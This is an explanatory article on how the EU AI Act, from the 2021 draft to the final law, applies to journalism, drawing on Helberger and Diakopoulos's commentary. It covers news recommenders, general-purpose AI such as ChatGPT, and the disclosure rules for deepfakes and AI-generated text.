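# Helberger and Diakopoulos on the EU AI Act and research into AI in media and journalism

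## The commentary and the draft law it discussed

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the first version on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, negotiated the text for three years and adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Early in that period, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote a ten-page commentary for the journal *Digital Journalism*, *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI* (2023). They wanted to explore what the proposal meant for media and journalism and to get media scholars to engage with it.

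Helberger is a professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* profile, she studies how algorithms and AI are changing the media, and how those changes affect media diversity and the media's role in democracy. Diakopoulos, at Northwestern University in the United States, works on computational journalism, the use of data and software to find, produce and distribute news. His book *Automating the News* came out in 2019.

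The commentary went online in 2022 and into print in October 2023. The most recent document in its notes is a Commission proposal of 23 February 2022, so Helberger and Diakopoulos were still working on it after that day. The commentary predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. A few months after that release, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the Act's risk-based approach was too limited. The commentary also predates the final law. In its first note, they explain that they discuss the Commission's text of April 2021 (the 2021 draft) and warn that both the substance and the article numbers could change, as they later did.

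### What the Commission proposed

The Commission did not plan a law at first. In 2018 it announced a group of outside experts on AI, who published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The experts also pointed to gaps in existing law, civil society organisations asked for binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. In February 2020 the Commission set out options for regulation and invited comments. It received 1,215, 152 of them from academic and research institutions.

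With its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It also wanted a single market, in which a company could sell the same AI system in every member state without having to meet different national rules. This second aim explains much of the draft's form. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), which the commentary's notes recommend for a fuller description, traces the draft's system of checks to EU product safety law. A manufacturer of medical devices, for example, has to show that a device meets the rules before selling it, and the Commission proposed much the same for dangerous AI.

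The draft law defined an AI system broadly, as software that uses one of a list of techniques and can, for goals set by people, generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing the environments they interact with". The Commission could update the list as technology changed. In *Promoting responsible AI*, a study of how European policy documents treat the news media, the journalism scholar Colin Porlezza (2023) observes that the definition covers several technologies already used in newsrooms. Helberger, van Drunen, Moeller and colleagues (2022) describe the range: tools that help journalists with their stories, fully automated articles, analysis of audience data, and news recommenders, which select or rank news items for each reader. An automated article is an example of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or altered.

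The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and expected most to need no new rules, so meeting the definition did not by itself create duties.

The draft law proposed to ban four practices: subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, the harmful exploitation of children's or disabled people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places.

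The draft allowed high-risk systems but controlled them strictly. Some were safety components of products that already needed outside inspection. The Commission listed the others by use in Annex III, under eight areas. These uses included recruitment and, as Pingen (2021) mentions, border control and the administration of justice. Classification depended on the intended purpose, the use for which the developer supplied the system, so the same technique could be high-risk in a hiring department and unregulated in a video game. The developer had to manage risks over the system's whole life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Before sale, the system had to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it met all these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the developer could carry out the check itself.

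The Commission proposed disclosure rules for chatbots, systems that detect emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Everything else, such as spam filters, would face no new duties, but the Commission encouraged developers to draw up codes of conduct committing them to meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

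The draft assigned duties by role as well as by risk. A provider developed an AI system, or had it developed, and put it on the market or into service under its own name. The other main role was the "user", any person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The word is misleading, because it covered a newspaper that licensed transcription software but not the newspaper's readers. The final law uses the clearer term "deployer" for the same role.

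A news organisation can be both a deployer and a provider. Porlezza gives the example of a publisher with its own chatbot, which takes on a provider's legal responsibilities even if another company supplied the underlying algorithm. Under the Commission's draft, a deployer of a high-risk system became a provider by putting the system into service under its own name, changing its intended purpose or modifying it substantially.

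Lawmakers added some parts of the law that matter to journalism only after the commentary appeared. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Its deepfake rule covered images, audio and video but not text. Lawmakers later added a duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless the text had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. They also rewrote the first article, which in the 2021 draft had only listed the types of rules the law would set. In the final *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024), that article includes democracy and the rule of law among the things to protect, along with health, safety and fundamental rights.

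### From ethics guidelines to binding rules

Helberger and Diakopoulos saw the draft as a way out of the many voluntary ethics guidelines, public and private, which they call an "increasingly opaque jungle". The draft was one of the first attempts anywhere to define responsible, human-centric AI in binding law.

The draft partly supports this reading. The Commission derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Advice on checking data for bias thus became a condition of sale for high-risk systems, while for other systems the Commission offered only voluntary codes of conduct. Porlezza thought that most newsroom uses would probably fall outside the high-risk tier, although the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters, feared that some might not. If he was right, journalism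 would still be governed largely by its own rules. Publishers have continued to write such rules. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), which compares news organisations' AI policies with the final Act, found several commitments that the law does not require, such as the *Financial Times*'s internal register of its AI uses.

Helberger and Diakopoulos also expected the Act to set a new tone for debate about responsible AI, in Europe and beyond, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had done before it. This forecast is fairly cautious, since it does not depend on other countries copying the law. The draft's reach gave it some support. The rules applied to providers anywhere in the world who put AI systems on the EU market, and to providers and deployers abroad if people in the EU used the system's output. The notes cite the article on scope and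 the recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that explains it. Without such a rule, a European company could escape the law by hiring a contractor outside the EU to run the system.

Helberger and Diakopoulos describe a growing community of researchers who want to give "responsible use" of AI a practical meaning. They see a role for these researchers in informing the rules while lawmakers are still writing them and in studying the consequences afterwards. Informing the rules was urgent in 2022 because Parliament and the Council had not yet settled the text.

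The notes show which provisions the authors thought relevant to this audience. Besides scope and the definition of AI, they cite:

- the duties of deployers of high-risk systems (Article 29)
- the criteria by which the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list (Article 7(2))
- the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 52(1))
- regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision (Article 53)
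- codes of conduct (Article 69)
- the entry in Annex III on police software for detecting deepfakes (point 6(c))

Very little of the draft law dealt specifically with newspapers, so a media scholar had to work out from its general provisions how it would affect a newsroom. That need was a fair part of the reason for writing the commentary.

### Journalists, newsrooms and readers

According to Porlezza, Helberger and Diakopoulos also hold that responsible AI depends on how people design and use a system, not just on how it is implemented. The organisation and the society around the system therefore matter a great deal, but they are often overlooked because regulators do not consider journalists and consumers. He quotes the pair as saying that lawmakers face "a complexity few policy makers have been prepared to deal with".

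For example, a newspaper might use a tool that suggests headlines. The developer decides what the tool should aim for, perhaps clicks. An editor accepts or rejects each suggestion. The newspaper's management decides whether the editor has time to think about it and whether she gets credit for choosing a duller but more accurate headline. Rules for the developer cover only the first of these decisions.

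How much of this did the 2021 draft cover? Design it covered thoroughly, at least for high-risk systems. It did not ignore use either. Under Article 29 the deployer of a high-risk system had to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- make sure that any input data under its control was relevant to the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it seemed to present a risk
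- report serious incidents and malfunctions to the provider
- keep the automatic logs under its control

The Commission also tried to influence use through design. Providers had to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them could understand their limits, guard against trusting the output too readily, and override or stop the system. Helberger and Diakopoulos acknowledge this approach in a passage that Porlezza quotes, where they describe measures to ensure use "in the right way", for example through well-designed human interfaces.

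The draft had few rules on internal organisation. Providers had to set out in writing which managers and staff were responsible for what, but deployers did not, and Article 29 expressly let them decide how to arrange their own staff and resources for human oversight. Yet internal organisation may be what matters most for a newspaper. Helberger, van Drunen, Moeller and colleagues argued later in 2022 that ethical AI in journalism is largely about the "responsible organization of processes" by which a newsroom identifies its values, debates them and checks its tools against them.

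All the duties in Article 29 applied only to high-risk systems. A publisher that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to monitor the software and keep its logs, but it would have had no such duties when using AI to choose its front page. The criticism that Porlezza reports therefore seems right about newsrooms, though it would be too harsh as a description of the whole draft.

Readers fared worse under the draft, whose list of "operators" covered providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not readers. The draft required chatbots to come with a notice that they were machines, and deepfakes to carry a disclosure, subject to an exception for freedom of expression. Anyone could consult the planned public database of high-risk systems, but it would have included few newsroom tools. Readers had no right under the draft to an explanation of why an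 AI system had shown them one story and not another, or to complain to an authority about it. Porlezza found media consumers almost invisible in the policy documents he studied, and cites Helberger and Diakopoulos as making the same observation.

Others objected to this gap in general terms. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, called in its *Draft AI Act* statement for accessible, affordable and effective legal remedies for people who want to contest automated decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the proposal's "unhelpfully oversimplified view" of how AI systems work.

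One argument for the Commission's approach is that product safety law keeps unsafe goods off the market without anyone having to file a complaint. Press freedom is also a reason to keep public authorities at a distance from journalism. Porlezza points out that the European Convention on Human Rights protects the form in which the press conveys ideas as well as the ideas themselves, so an official check on a newsroom's algorithms might conflict with that freedom. This is a good argument against inspecting newspapers, but a weaker one against giving readers information.

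The Commission meant the AI Act to work alongside other laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the proposals have to be read together, and the commentary's notes cite several of them, including drafts on data sharing and political advertising and the plan for a Media Freedom Act. The most important for news audiences was the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society. Porlezza notes that consumers have a stronger position under this law. But its duties on recommendation apply to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and a newspaper that ranks its own articles on its own website does not count as one.

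## News recommenders and ChatGPT under the Act's risk categories

Suppose a newspaper licenses software that ranks the articles on its home page for each reader, based on what that reader has opened before. This news recommender counted as an AI system under the 2021 draft, because the definition expressly covered recommendations. To find out which rules applied to it, the newspaper's lawyers would have had to check the draft's risk categories one by one.

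None of the bans applied to the recommender. A home page is not a safety component of a product, so the recommender could be high-risk only if Annex III listed its use. The annex's eight areas were biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and "administration of justice and democratic processes". The only use the Commission listed under the last area was software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, so that area did not include news recommenders. The disclosure rules did not cover them either.

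The draft therefore imposed no duties on the newspaper for its recommender. This reflected the European Commission's general intention, stated in its explanatory memorandum, to impose burdens only where an AI system was likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights and safety.

If the Commission had listed news ranking as high-risk, a newspaper would have had the duties of a deployer under Article 29, such as monitoring the recommender and keeping its automatic logs. The logs might have been the most useful part, because an editor could have used them after an election campaign to work out which stories the software had shown to whom, depending on what the supplier had chosen to record. As things stood, a newspaper had to negotiate for such logs, or for proof that the supplier had checked its training data for bias.

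The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list later. Under Article 7(2) it had to consider, among other things, how widely a system was used, what harm it had already done, how many people it could affect, whether they could opt out, how much power and knowledge they had compared with the deployer, and whether the outcome was easy to reverse. Some of these criteria fit a news recommender fairly well. A large newspaper's ranking affects many people at once, and they know far less about it than the publisher does. But readers can easily go to another newspaper, and one poor recommendation rarely does lasting harm. The Commission might never have weighed these criteria, because Article 7(1) allowed it to add uses only within the eight existing areas, and for news that again left only "democratic processes".

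The remaining options were voluntary. A developer could apply to test its recommender in a regulatory sandbox under Article 53. That would help a company unsure how to meet the high-risk requirements, but a newspaper's supplier did not have to meet them. Under Article 69, publishers could draw up a code of conduct and promise to follow the same requirements, but the draft set no penalty for breaking that promise.

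### The stricter rules for platforms

By contrast, a social media platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that recommends the same newspaper's articles must assess risks to society under the Digital Services Act. According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence, the platform has to consider illegal content, fundamental rights (including media freedom and pluralism), civic discourse and elections, and harms such as gender-based violence and damage to public health. It must examine how its recommender contributes to each of these risks, take reasonable measures against them and undergo an independent audit every year.

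Lazaro Cabrera (2024) explains in *Freedom of Expression* that platforms must tell users the recommender's main parameters and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling.

So Facebook has to consider whether its ranking narrows the range of news people see, while a newspaper does not have to do so for its own home page. Some of this difference is justified, because platforms reach far more people, and a newspaper's recommender chooses only among articles that its editors have approved and for which the publisher is legally responsible. But a reader whose home page fills with sport and crime may miss other news just as easily as someone scrolling through a platform.

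### Recommenders in the final Act

According to Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at the news service MLex, Green members of the European Parliament proposed classifying the recommenders of very large platforms as high-risk. Parliament included social media recommenders in its negotiating position of June 2023, but the final Act does not list them. Bertuzzi adds that they might still count as high-risk under the vague entry on access to self-employment. Neither the proposed listing nor this entry was meant to cover a newspaper that ranks its own articles.

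ALAIT (2024), an Austrian initiative, disagrees with the low rating and puts news recommenders in the "high risk" class of its own scale, citing compulsive news reading, echo chambers and polarisation. Its rating depends on the evidence for these effects, and researchers dispute how far recommenders cause echo chambers.

Lawmakers did add a second use under "democratic processes" in point 8(b) of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended to influence how people vote or the result of an election or referendum. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. In *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, an expert opinion for the Swiss Federal Media Commission, Helberger (2024) found the wording vague. She thought it could extend to recommenders that show people political content based on their profiles, and even to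 data journalism about an election. Lazaro Cabrera also considered it an open question whether point 8(b) covers recommenders.

In May 2026, the European Commission gave a provisional answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the relevant passages. The Commission reads the entry as covering only systems that someone specifically intends to affect voters' choices or turnout. It expressly excludes general recommenders that show political content among other things, though it concedes that these can influence political opinions. On this reading, an ordinary news recommender is not high-risk. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

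Other newsroom tools are more likely to count as high-risk. The Commission puts voting advice applications in this category if they use AI to match a person's answers with the positions of parties or candidates, regardless of who runs them. News organisations in several countries publish such tools. A recommender that a newspaper tuned before an election to get more readers to vote might also qualify, since the Commission mentions turnout as well as vote choice. EPD wants the guidelines to explicitly cover recommenders tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

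The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, but as Lazaro Cabrera points out, a system that profiles people always keeps it. A provider whose personalised system fell under the entry would therefore find the label hard to avoid. The newspaper would have lighter duties than the provider. Helberger expects media organisations not to have to assess the impact on fundamental rights, because they are not bodies governed by public law, although a public broadcaster might be one.

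The provisions discussed above now have these numbers:

| Provision | 2021 draft | Final Act | Effect on an ordinary news recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | Article 29 | Article 26 | None |
| Criteria for adding high-risk uses | Article 7(2) | Article 7(2) | None unless the Commission adds the use |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Article 53 | Article 57 | Optional |
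| Codes of conduct | Article 69 | Article 95 | Voluntary |

Under Article 7, as in the draft, the Commission can add only uses within the existing areas to the high-risk list, and a new area for the media would need new legislation. However, CMPF suggests that the Commission could reconsider and classify recommenders as high-risk, and Helberger writes that it can add new areas to the list.

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which had twice missed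 their deadline for the technical standards that developers need. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay only gives the EU more time and leaves the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay does not affect the newspaper's recommender, but a publisher with an AI voting advice application or software that screens job applicants gets another 16 months to comply.

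### Why ChatGPT did not fit

A news recommender has a definite purpose, whereas ChatGPT can draft a headline, grade a school essay or assess a job application. Annex III covers the last two uses but not the first. In their essay of February 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Helberger and Diakopoulos explained that this range of uses was a problem for a law that sorted AI systems by the use their provider intended, because customers largely decide how ChatGPT is used.

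Lawmakers could apply the strict rules only once somebody used the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this would be too late, because any bias or unlawfully used material in the training data would already have spread to many applications. The text then under negotiation also let providers avoid the strict rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, which left them with incentives "potentially close to zero" to deal with such problems early. Lawmakers could instead treat every such system as high-risk because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose, but then they would risk regulating far too much.

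Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed giving general-purpose AI its own "general-risk" category, with duties designed for it. These duties should address what they call extraction fairness, or whether companies may exploit other people's work on a huge scale without their knowledge or permission, and without crediting or paying them.

The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which has applied since August 2025. It regulates the underlying model, such as GPT, separately from a service built on it, such as ChatGPT. All providers of such models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, although many open-source models are exempt. A newspaper can use the summary to find out whether its articles might be in the training data, and it can reserve its rights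 so that a company needs a licence to train on them. This gives newspapers some knowledge and control of how their work is used, but the Act does not require companies to acknowledge or pay them. Helberger notes that it also does nothing to encourage collective licensing, which might help newspapers too small to sue or strike a deal.

The Act largely adopted the proposal for a separate category, but the duties it attaches are light. Parliament had wanted all such models to have safeguards against producing illegal content, but Helberger notes that the final text omitted this. Most providers do not have to test their models for risks.

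The difficulty about purpose also remains for services such as ChatGPT. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises that the customer still determines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool, and may take on a provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. A newspaper that asked a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on those duties. The provider's safeguards matter too, because the Commission's draft guidelines exclude a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral, factual information about elections. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, and asks the Commission to state the rule more clearly. Publishers that let readers question a chatbot during an election campaign also have good reason to want a clearer rule.

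### Monitoring and contracts

Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that anyone could list the dangers of generative AI in advance. Parliament was then worried mainly about people mistaking AI output for human work, but Helberger and Diakopoulos thought that factual errors, too much reliance on the chatbot's advice, or more cases than regulators could handle might matter as much. They suggested that providers of very large models should instead regularly look for risks to society and reduce them, as the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

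Lawmakers adopted this idea only for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so it could cover damage to public debate. But CMPF observes that the Act never expressly applies the concept to the media, whereas the Digital Services Act names media pluralism. A provider could therefore assess other risks thoroughly and give little thought to news.

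In their third proposal, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked for regulators to check whether the terms of use for general-purpose systems were fair and adequate. These terms set out what customers may do with a system and who is responsible if something goes wrong. OpenAI at the time included news in its list of riskier uses, which carried extra obligations for customers, while the draft Act did not treat news as needing special care. Helberger and Diakopoulos found such terms useful but worried that a powerful provider could use them to shift liability onto weaker customers.

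The final Act contains no general check of this kind. The nearest provision, Article 25, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary model contract terms. In her Swiss opinion, Helberger still counts contracts among the gaps. She mentions clauses that let a company change or end its service without warning, which could be serious for a newsroom whose tools depend on it. Other clauses forbid customers from reverse-engineering or scraping a model, which could hinder journalists investigating it.

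### Fewer duties and fewer guarantees

At an online panel in January 2024, Helberger concluded that the Act offers news organisations "fewer legal guarantees and fewer legal requirements", according to *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024), published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. Fewer requirements mean fewer guarantees because a supplier's duties protect its customers. A company that buys recruitment software will be able to rely on the supplier having tested and documented it under the high-risk rules, but a newspaper that buys a news recommender will not.

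Helberger's Swiss opinion discusses this in more detail for general-purpose AI. A publisher that builds its own chatbot on someone else's model can ask for technical information about the model, but one that subscribes to a finished service cannot assume that the underlying model was trained on lawful data or tested for harm to the media, unless that model is among the most powerful. This could push newsrooms towards the largest companies, although lawmakers had kept the rules light partly to help smaller European developers. Newsrooms already depend increasingly on outside companies for their AI tools, and *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies* (van Drunen, 2025) examines this trend as a threat to media freedom.

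National governments have limited room to fill the gap. The Act is a maximum harmonisation law, so member states cannot adopt stricter rules on matters it already regulates.

Diakopoulos told the panel he was struck that the Act did not put media in a higher risk class, given the part generative AI plays in misinformation. Radsch (2024), in *The AI Act and the Existential Risk Facing Journalism*, also thought the Act did too little. Helberger is more doubtful that the high-risk rules would help. She argues that they deal mainly with defects in the system itself, and much less with human error or the lack of ethical guidelines in a newsroom. It is also unclear how a company would measure the effect of its software on freedom of expression.

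Press freedom is also a strong argument for leaving editorial uses alone. Agnes Stenbom, who spoke for the industry on the panel, wanted room to experiment without heavy paperwork and warned that very detailed transparency rules could come close to regulating journalism. But she also urged publishers to work out good practice together. Helberger likewise acknowledges the media's long tradition of self-regulation and freedom from state interference as an argument against special rules for the sector. News Media Europe (2026) similarly argues that strict data protection rules written for global platforms should not apply to publishers.

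If a news recommender were classed as high-risk, public authorities responsible for fundamental rights could demand documentation about it and, if that was not enough, ask for technical tests. These powers would let the state look into how a newspaper decides which stories to make prominent. A government hostile to the press could misuse them, which seems a good reason to keep ordinary news recommenders off the high-risk list.

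It is not a good reason for newspapers to have so few guarantees from their suppliers. A duty on an AI company to test its model, or to give customers notice before withdrawing a service, would not involve any official in editorial decisions. If anything, it would make newsrooms more independent. For now, a small newspaper has to judge its suppliers largely by itself, with the help of advice such as the guidelines on buying AI systems that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, issued for news organisations in 2023.

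## Synthetic images, voices and articles under the disclosure rules

Article 52 of the 2021 draft dealt with deception. It applied to certain kinds of AI system regardless of their risk category, so a newspaper could fall under it even if none of its tools were on the high-risk list. According to the public relations magazine Influence (2021), Article 52 required notices for chatbots and for systems that read emotions or biometric data, and a label for deepfakes.

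Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the European Commission, said that a deepfake would need a label except where the law authorised its use for law enforcement or where it served freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences. The deepfake rule did not cover text, so a newspaper could have had software write every article on its website without telling readers.

News reporting is an exercise of freedom of expression, so a newspaper might have claimed the second exception for a fake photograph on its front page. In *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Proposed AI Act*, Fernandez expected that people would interpret the exceptions differently and that many deepfakes would go unlabelled as a result.

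The notes to *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI* cite a BBC article and The Fix's *Digitale Revolution* (2021) as examples from the media. The latter is about the largest Norwegian daily, which had launched a synthetic voiceover for its stories to keep subscribers.

Under the draft, a generic computer voice that resembled nobody was not a deepfake, but a copy of a well-known presenter's voice could be one if listeners would think she had read the article herself. Majid (2023) describes a copy of this kind in *Norway’s biggest daily doubles audio audience with AI-voiced articles*. The newspaper *Aftenposten* based its AI voice on Anne Lindholm, one of its podcast hosts, and found that its audio articles drew about as many listeners as its podcasts.

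### Strict rules for detecting deepfakes, a label for making them

Point 6(c) of Annex III, which the commentary's notes cite, put police software for detecting deepfakes under the strict high-risk rules. Developers of software for making deepfakes had none of these duties, and their professional customers only had to add a label. Fernandez noticed the same contrast and added that the two technologies are hard to separate, because developers often improve generators and detectors by training them against each other.

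This odd result came from the Commission's method of sorting AI systems by use. If a police detector wrongly classifies a genuine video as fake, a court may lose important evidence, and if it classifies a fake as genuine, an innocent person may face charges. A newspaper that checks readers' videos with a similar tool has no such power over anyone, and the draft did not list that use. The method explains the strict rules for police better than the mild rules for people who make deepfakes, who can also do serious harm. The final Annex III no longer mentions deepfake detection, but it does list police tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence, which could include a detector.

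Fernandez doubted that the label would achieve much. Article 52 contained no explicit sanction, and the Commission would have had to amend Annex III before a harmful deepfake product faced stricter rules. She also thought that the national market surveillance authorities, which normally check product safety, lacked the forensic skills to investigate manipulated media. She was mainly concerned for victims, above all women whose faces appear in fake pornography, who gain little from a label identifying the video as artificial.

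### From Article 52 to Article 50

The final Act's disclosure rules are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers kept the notice for chatbots and the label for deepfakes. They added a duty for providers to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it, and a duty for deployers to label some AI-generated text.

A company that breaks the disclosure rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). Anyone, including readers, can complain to a market surveillance authority about a missing label, an option the 2021 draft did not give them.

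Two documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set out its reading of the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives more practical instructions. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew it up. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply. A publisher that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and may have to answer more questions from the authorities.

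### Marks for software

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and provide a means of detection. Readers do not normally see these marks. Under the code, providers use at least two layers for images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata (information stored with the file) and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short texts need no mark. Providers must watermark text of more than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in a very long text.

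Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with this duty. No other part of Article 50 had such a transition period.

Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The European Commission counts spelling correction, noise reduction, transcription and translation as standard editing, but an AI-written summary needs a mark. The rule does not cover news recommenders because they select or rank existing articles without creating anything.

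A newspaper that licenses a text generator can leave the marking to its supplier, which gives it one legal guarantee that it lacks when it licenses a recommender. If it develops the generator itself, it is both provider and deployer and must do the marking as well as any labelling.

### Labels for readers

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special software, so a newspaper cannot rely on its supplier's hidden marks. The deployer is the newspaper rather than the journalist who typed the prompt, even if a freelancer operates the tool on the newspaper's behalf. A broadcaster that merely shows a deepfake made by a viewer is not a deployer of the system that produced it, so the AI Act does not oblige the broadcaster to label the video, although media law or professional standards may.

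The Commission interprets "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" broadly. The subject does not have to be real, as long as it could plausibly exist or have existed, and the deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. On this reading, a realistic photograph of an invented voter at a polling station can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event is not one.

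Broadcasters objected to an earlier version of the guidelines. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) warned in June that the definition was too broad and would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. The final guidelines exclude minor changes such as colour correction and, in some contexts, removing a passer-by from the background. But the Commission adds that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image may mislead people about its authenticity. Picture desks will have to decide case by case, and cautious ones may well label more than they need to.

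The exception for freedom of expression is much narrower than in the draft. Art, fiction and satire still need a disclosure, though publishers can place it where it does not spoil the work. News reporting does not qualify for this lighter treatment. If a deepfake both informs and entertains, the Commission wants the standard label.

The new text rule also covers text that AI has only altered. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate. Most serious journalism would qualify. An article behind a paywall still counts as published.

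Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings, accessible to people with disabilities where accessibility law applies, and available no later than a person's first contact with the system or content. A line in the terms of use is not enough. Signatories of the code use a label with the letters "AI", for which the EU offers free icons. In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified".

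Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026 or texts they published before that date. But the new rule covers a text that software generated in July and a newspaper published in September.

### What an editor has to do

Whether a newspaper can use the editorial exemption depends on what counts as human review, editorial control and editorial responsibility. The European Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, which must include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval, review by a second AI system or an editorial policy that exists only on paper does not count. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI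 to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An editorial board, a publishing company or an individual can hold it, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

Under the code, media companies that already follow editorial standards and are subject to media regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name the person or organisation responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they do not have to document the review of each text.

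### One election story in five forms

A newspaper publishes a story about the result of a city election the day after the vote. The table shows what the newspaper would have had to tell its audience under the 2021 draft and what it has to tell them now, assuming the image and the voice are realistic enough to count as deepfakes. The table omits the hidden marks because the AI system's provider is responsible for them.

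| Form of the story | 2021 draft | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI text that an editor checked and approved | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI text that nobody read | Nothing | A label at the start |
| Realistic AI image | A label, unless the exception for freedom of expression applied | A label, even if an editor approved the image |
| Cloned voice | A disclosure, with the same exception | A disclosure, even if an editor approved the recording |
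| Chatbot on the newspaper's website | A notice, unless it was obvious | A notice, unless it is obvious |

The first version needs no label if the editor checks the figures against the official count, corrects any errors and approves the text. If the newspaper later uses AI to summarize the article for its app, the summary needs a label unless somebody checks it too. This applies even if a reporter wrote the original article. The Commission gives a similar example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

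A newspaper has to label AI text that nobody reads before publication, for example above the text or near the headline. It can limit the label to the part that AI wrote. This is the clearest change from the draft.

A synthetic image in an election article might show the winning candidate waving to a crowd that never gathered. The image needs a label even if an editor approved it and the article states the result correctly, because the editorial exemption covers only text. Under the code, the label normally goes on the image itself, for instance in the top right corner.

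The newspaper also offers the story as audio, in a copy of its podcast host's voice. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include cloned voices of a newspaper's podcast presenters discussing the news, so this recording probably counts as one. Signatories of the code put a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning and also show a visible label if the listener has a screen. With the first version of the text, listeners learn that the voice is artificial, but neither they nor readers learn that AI wrote the words.

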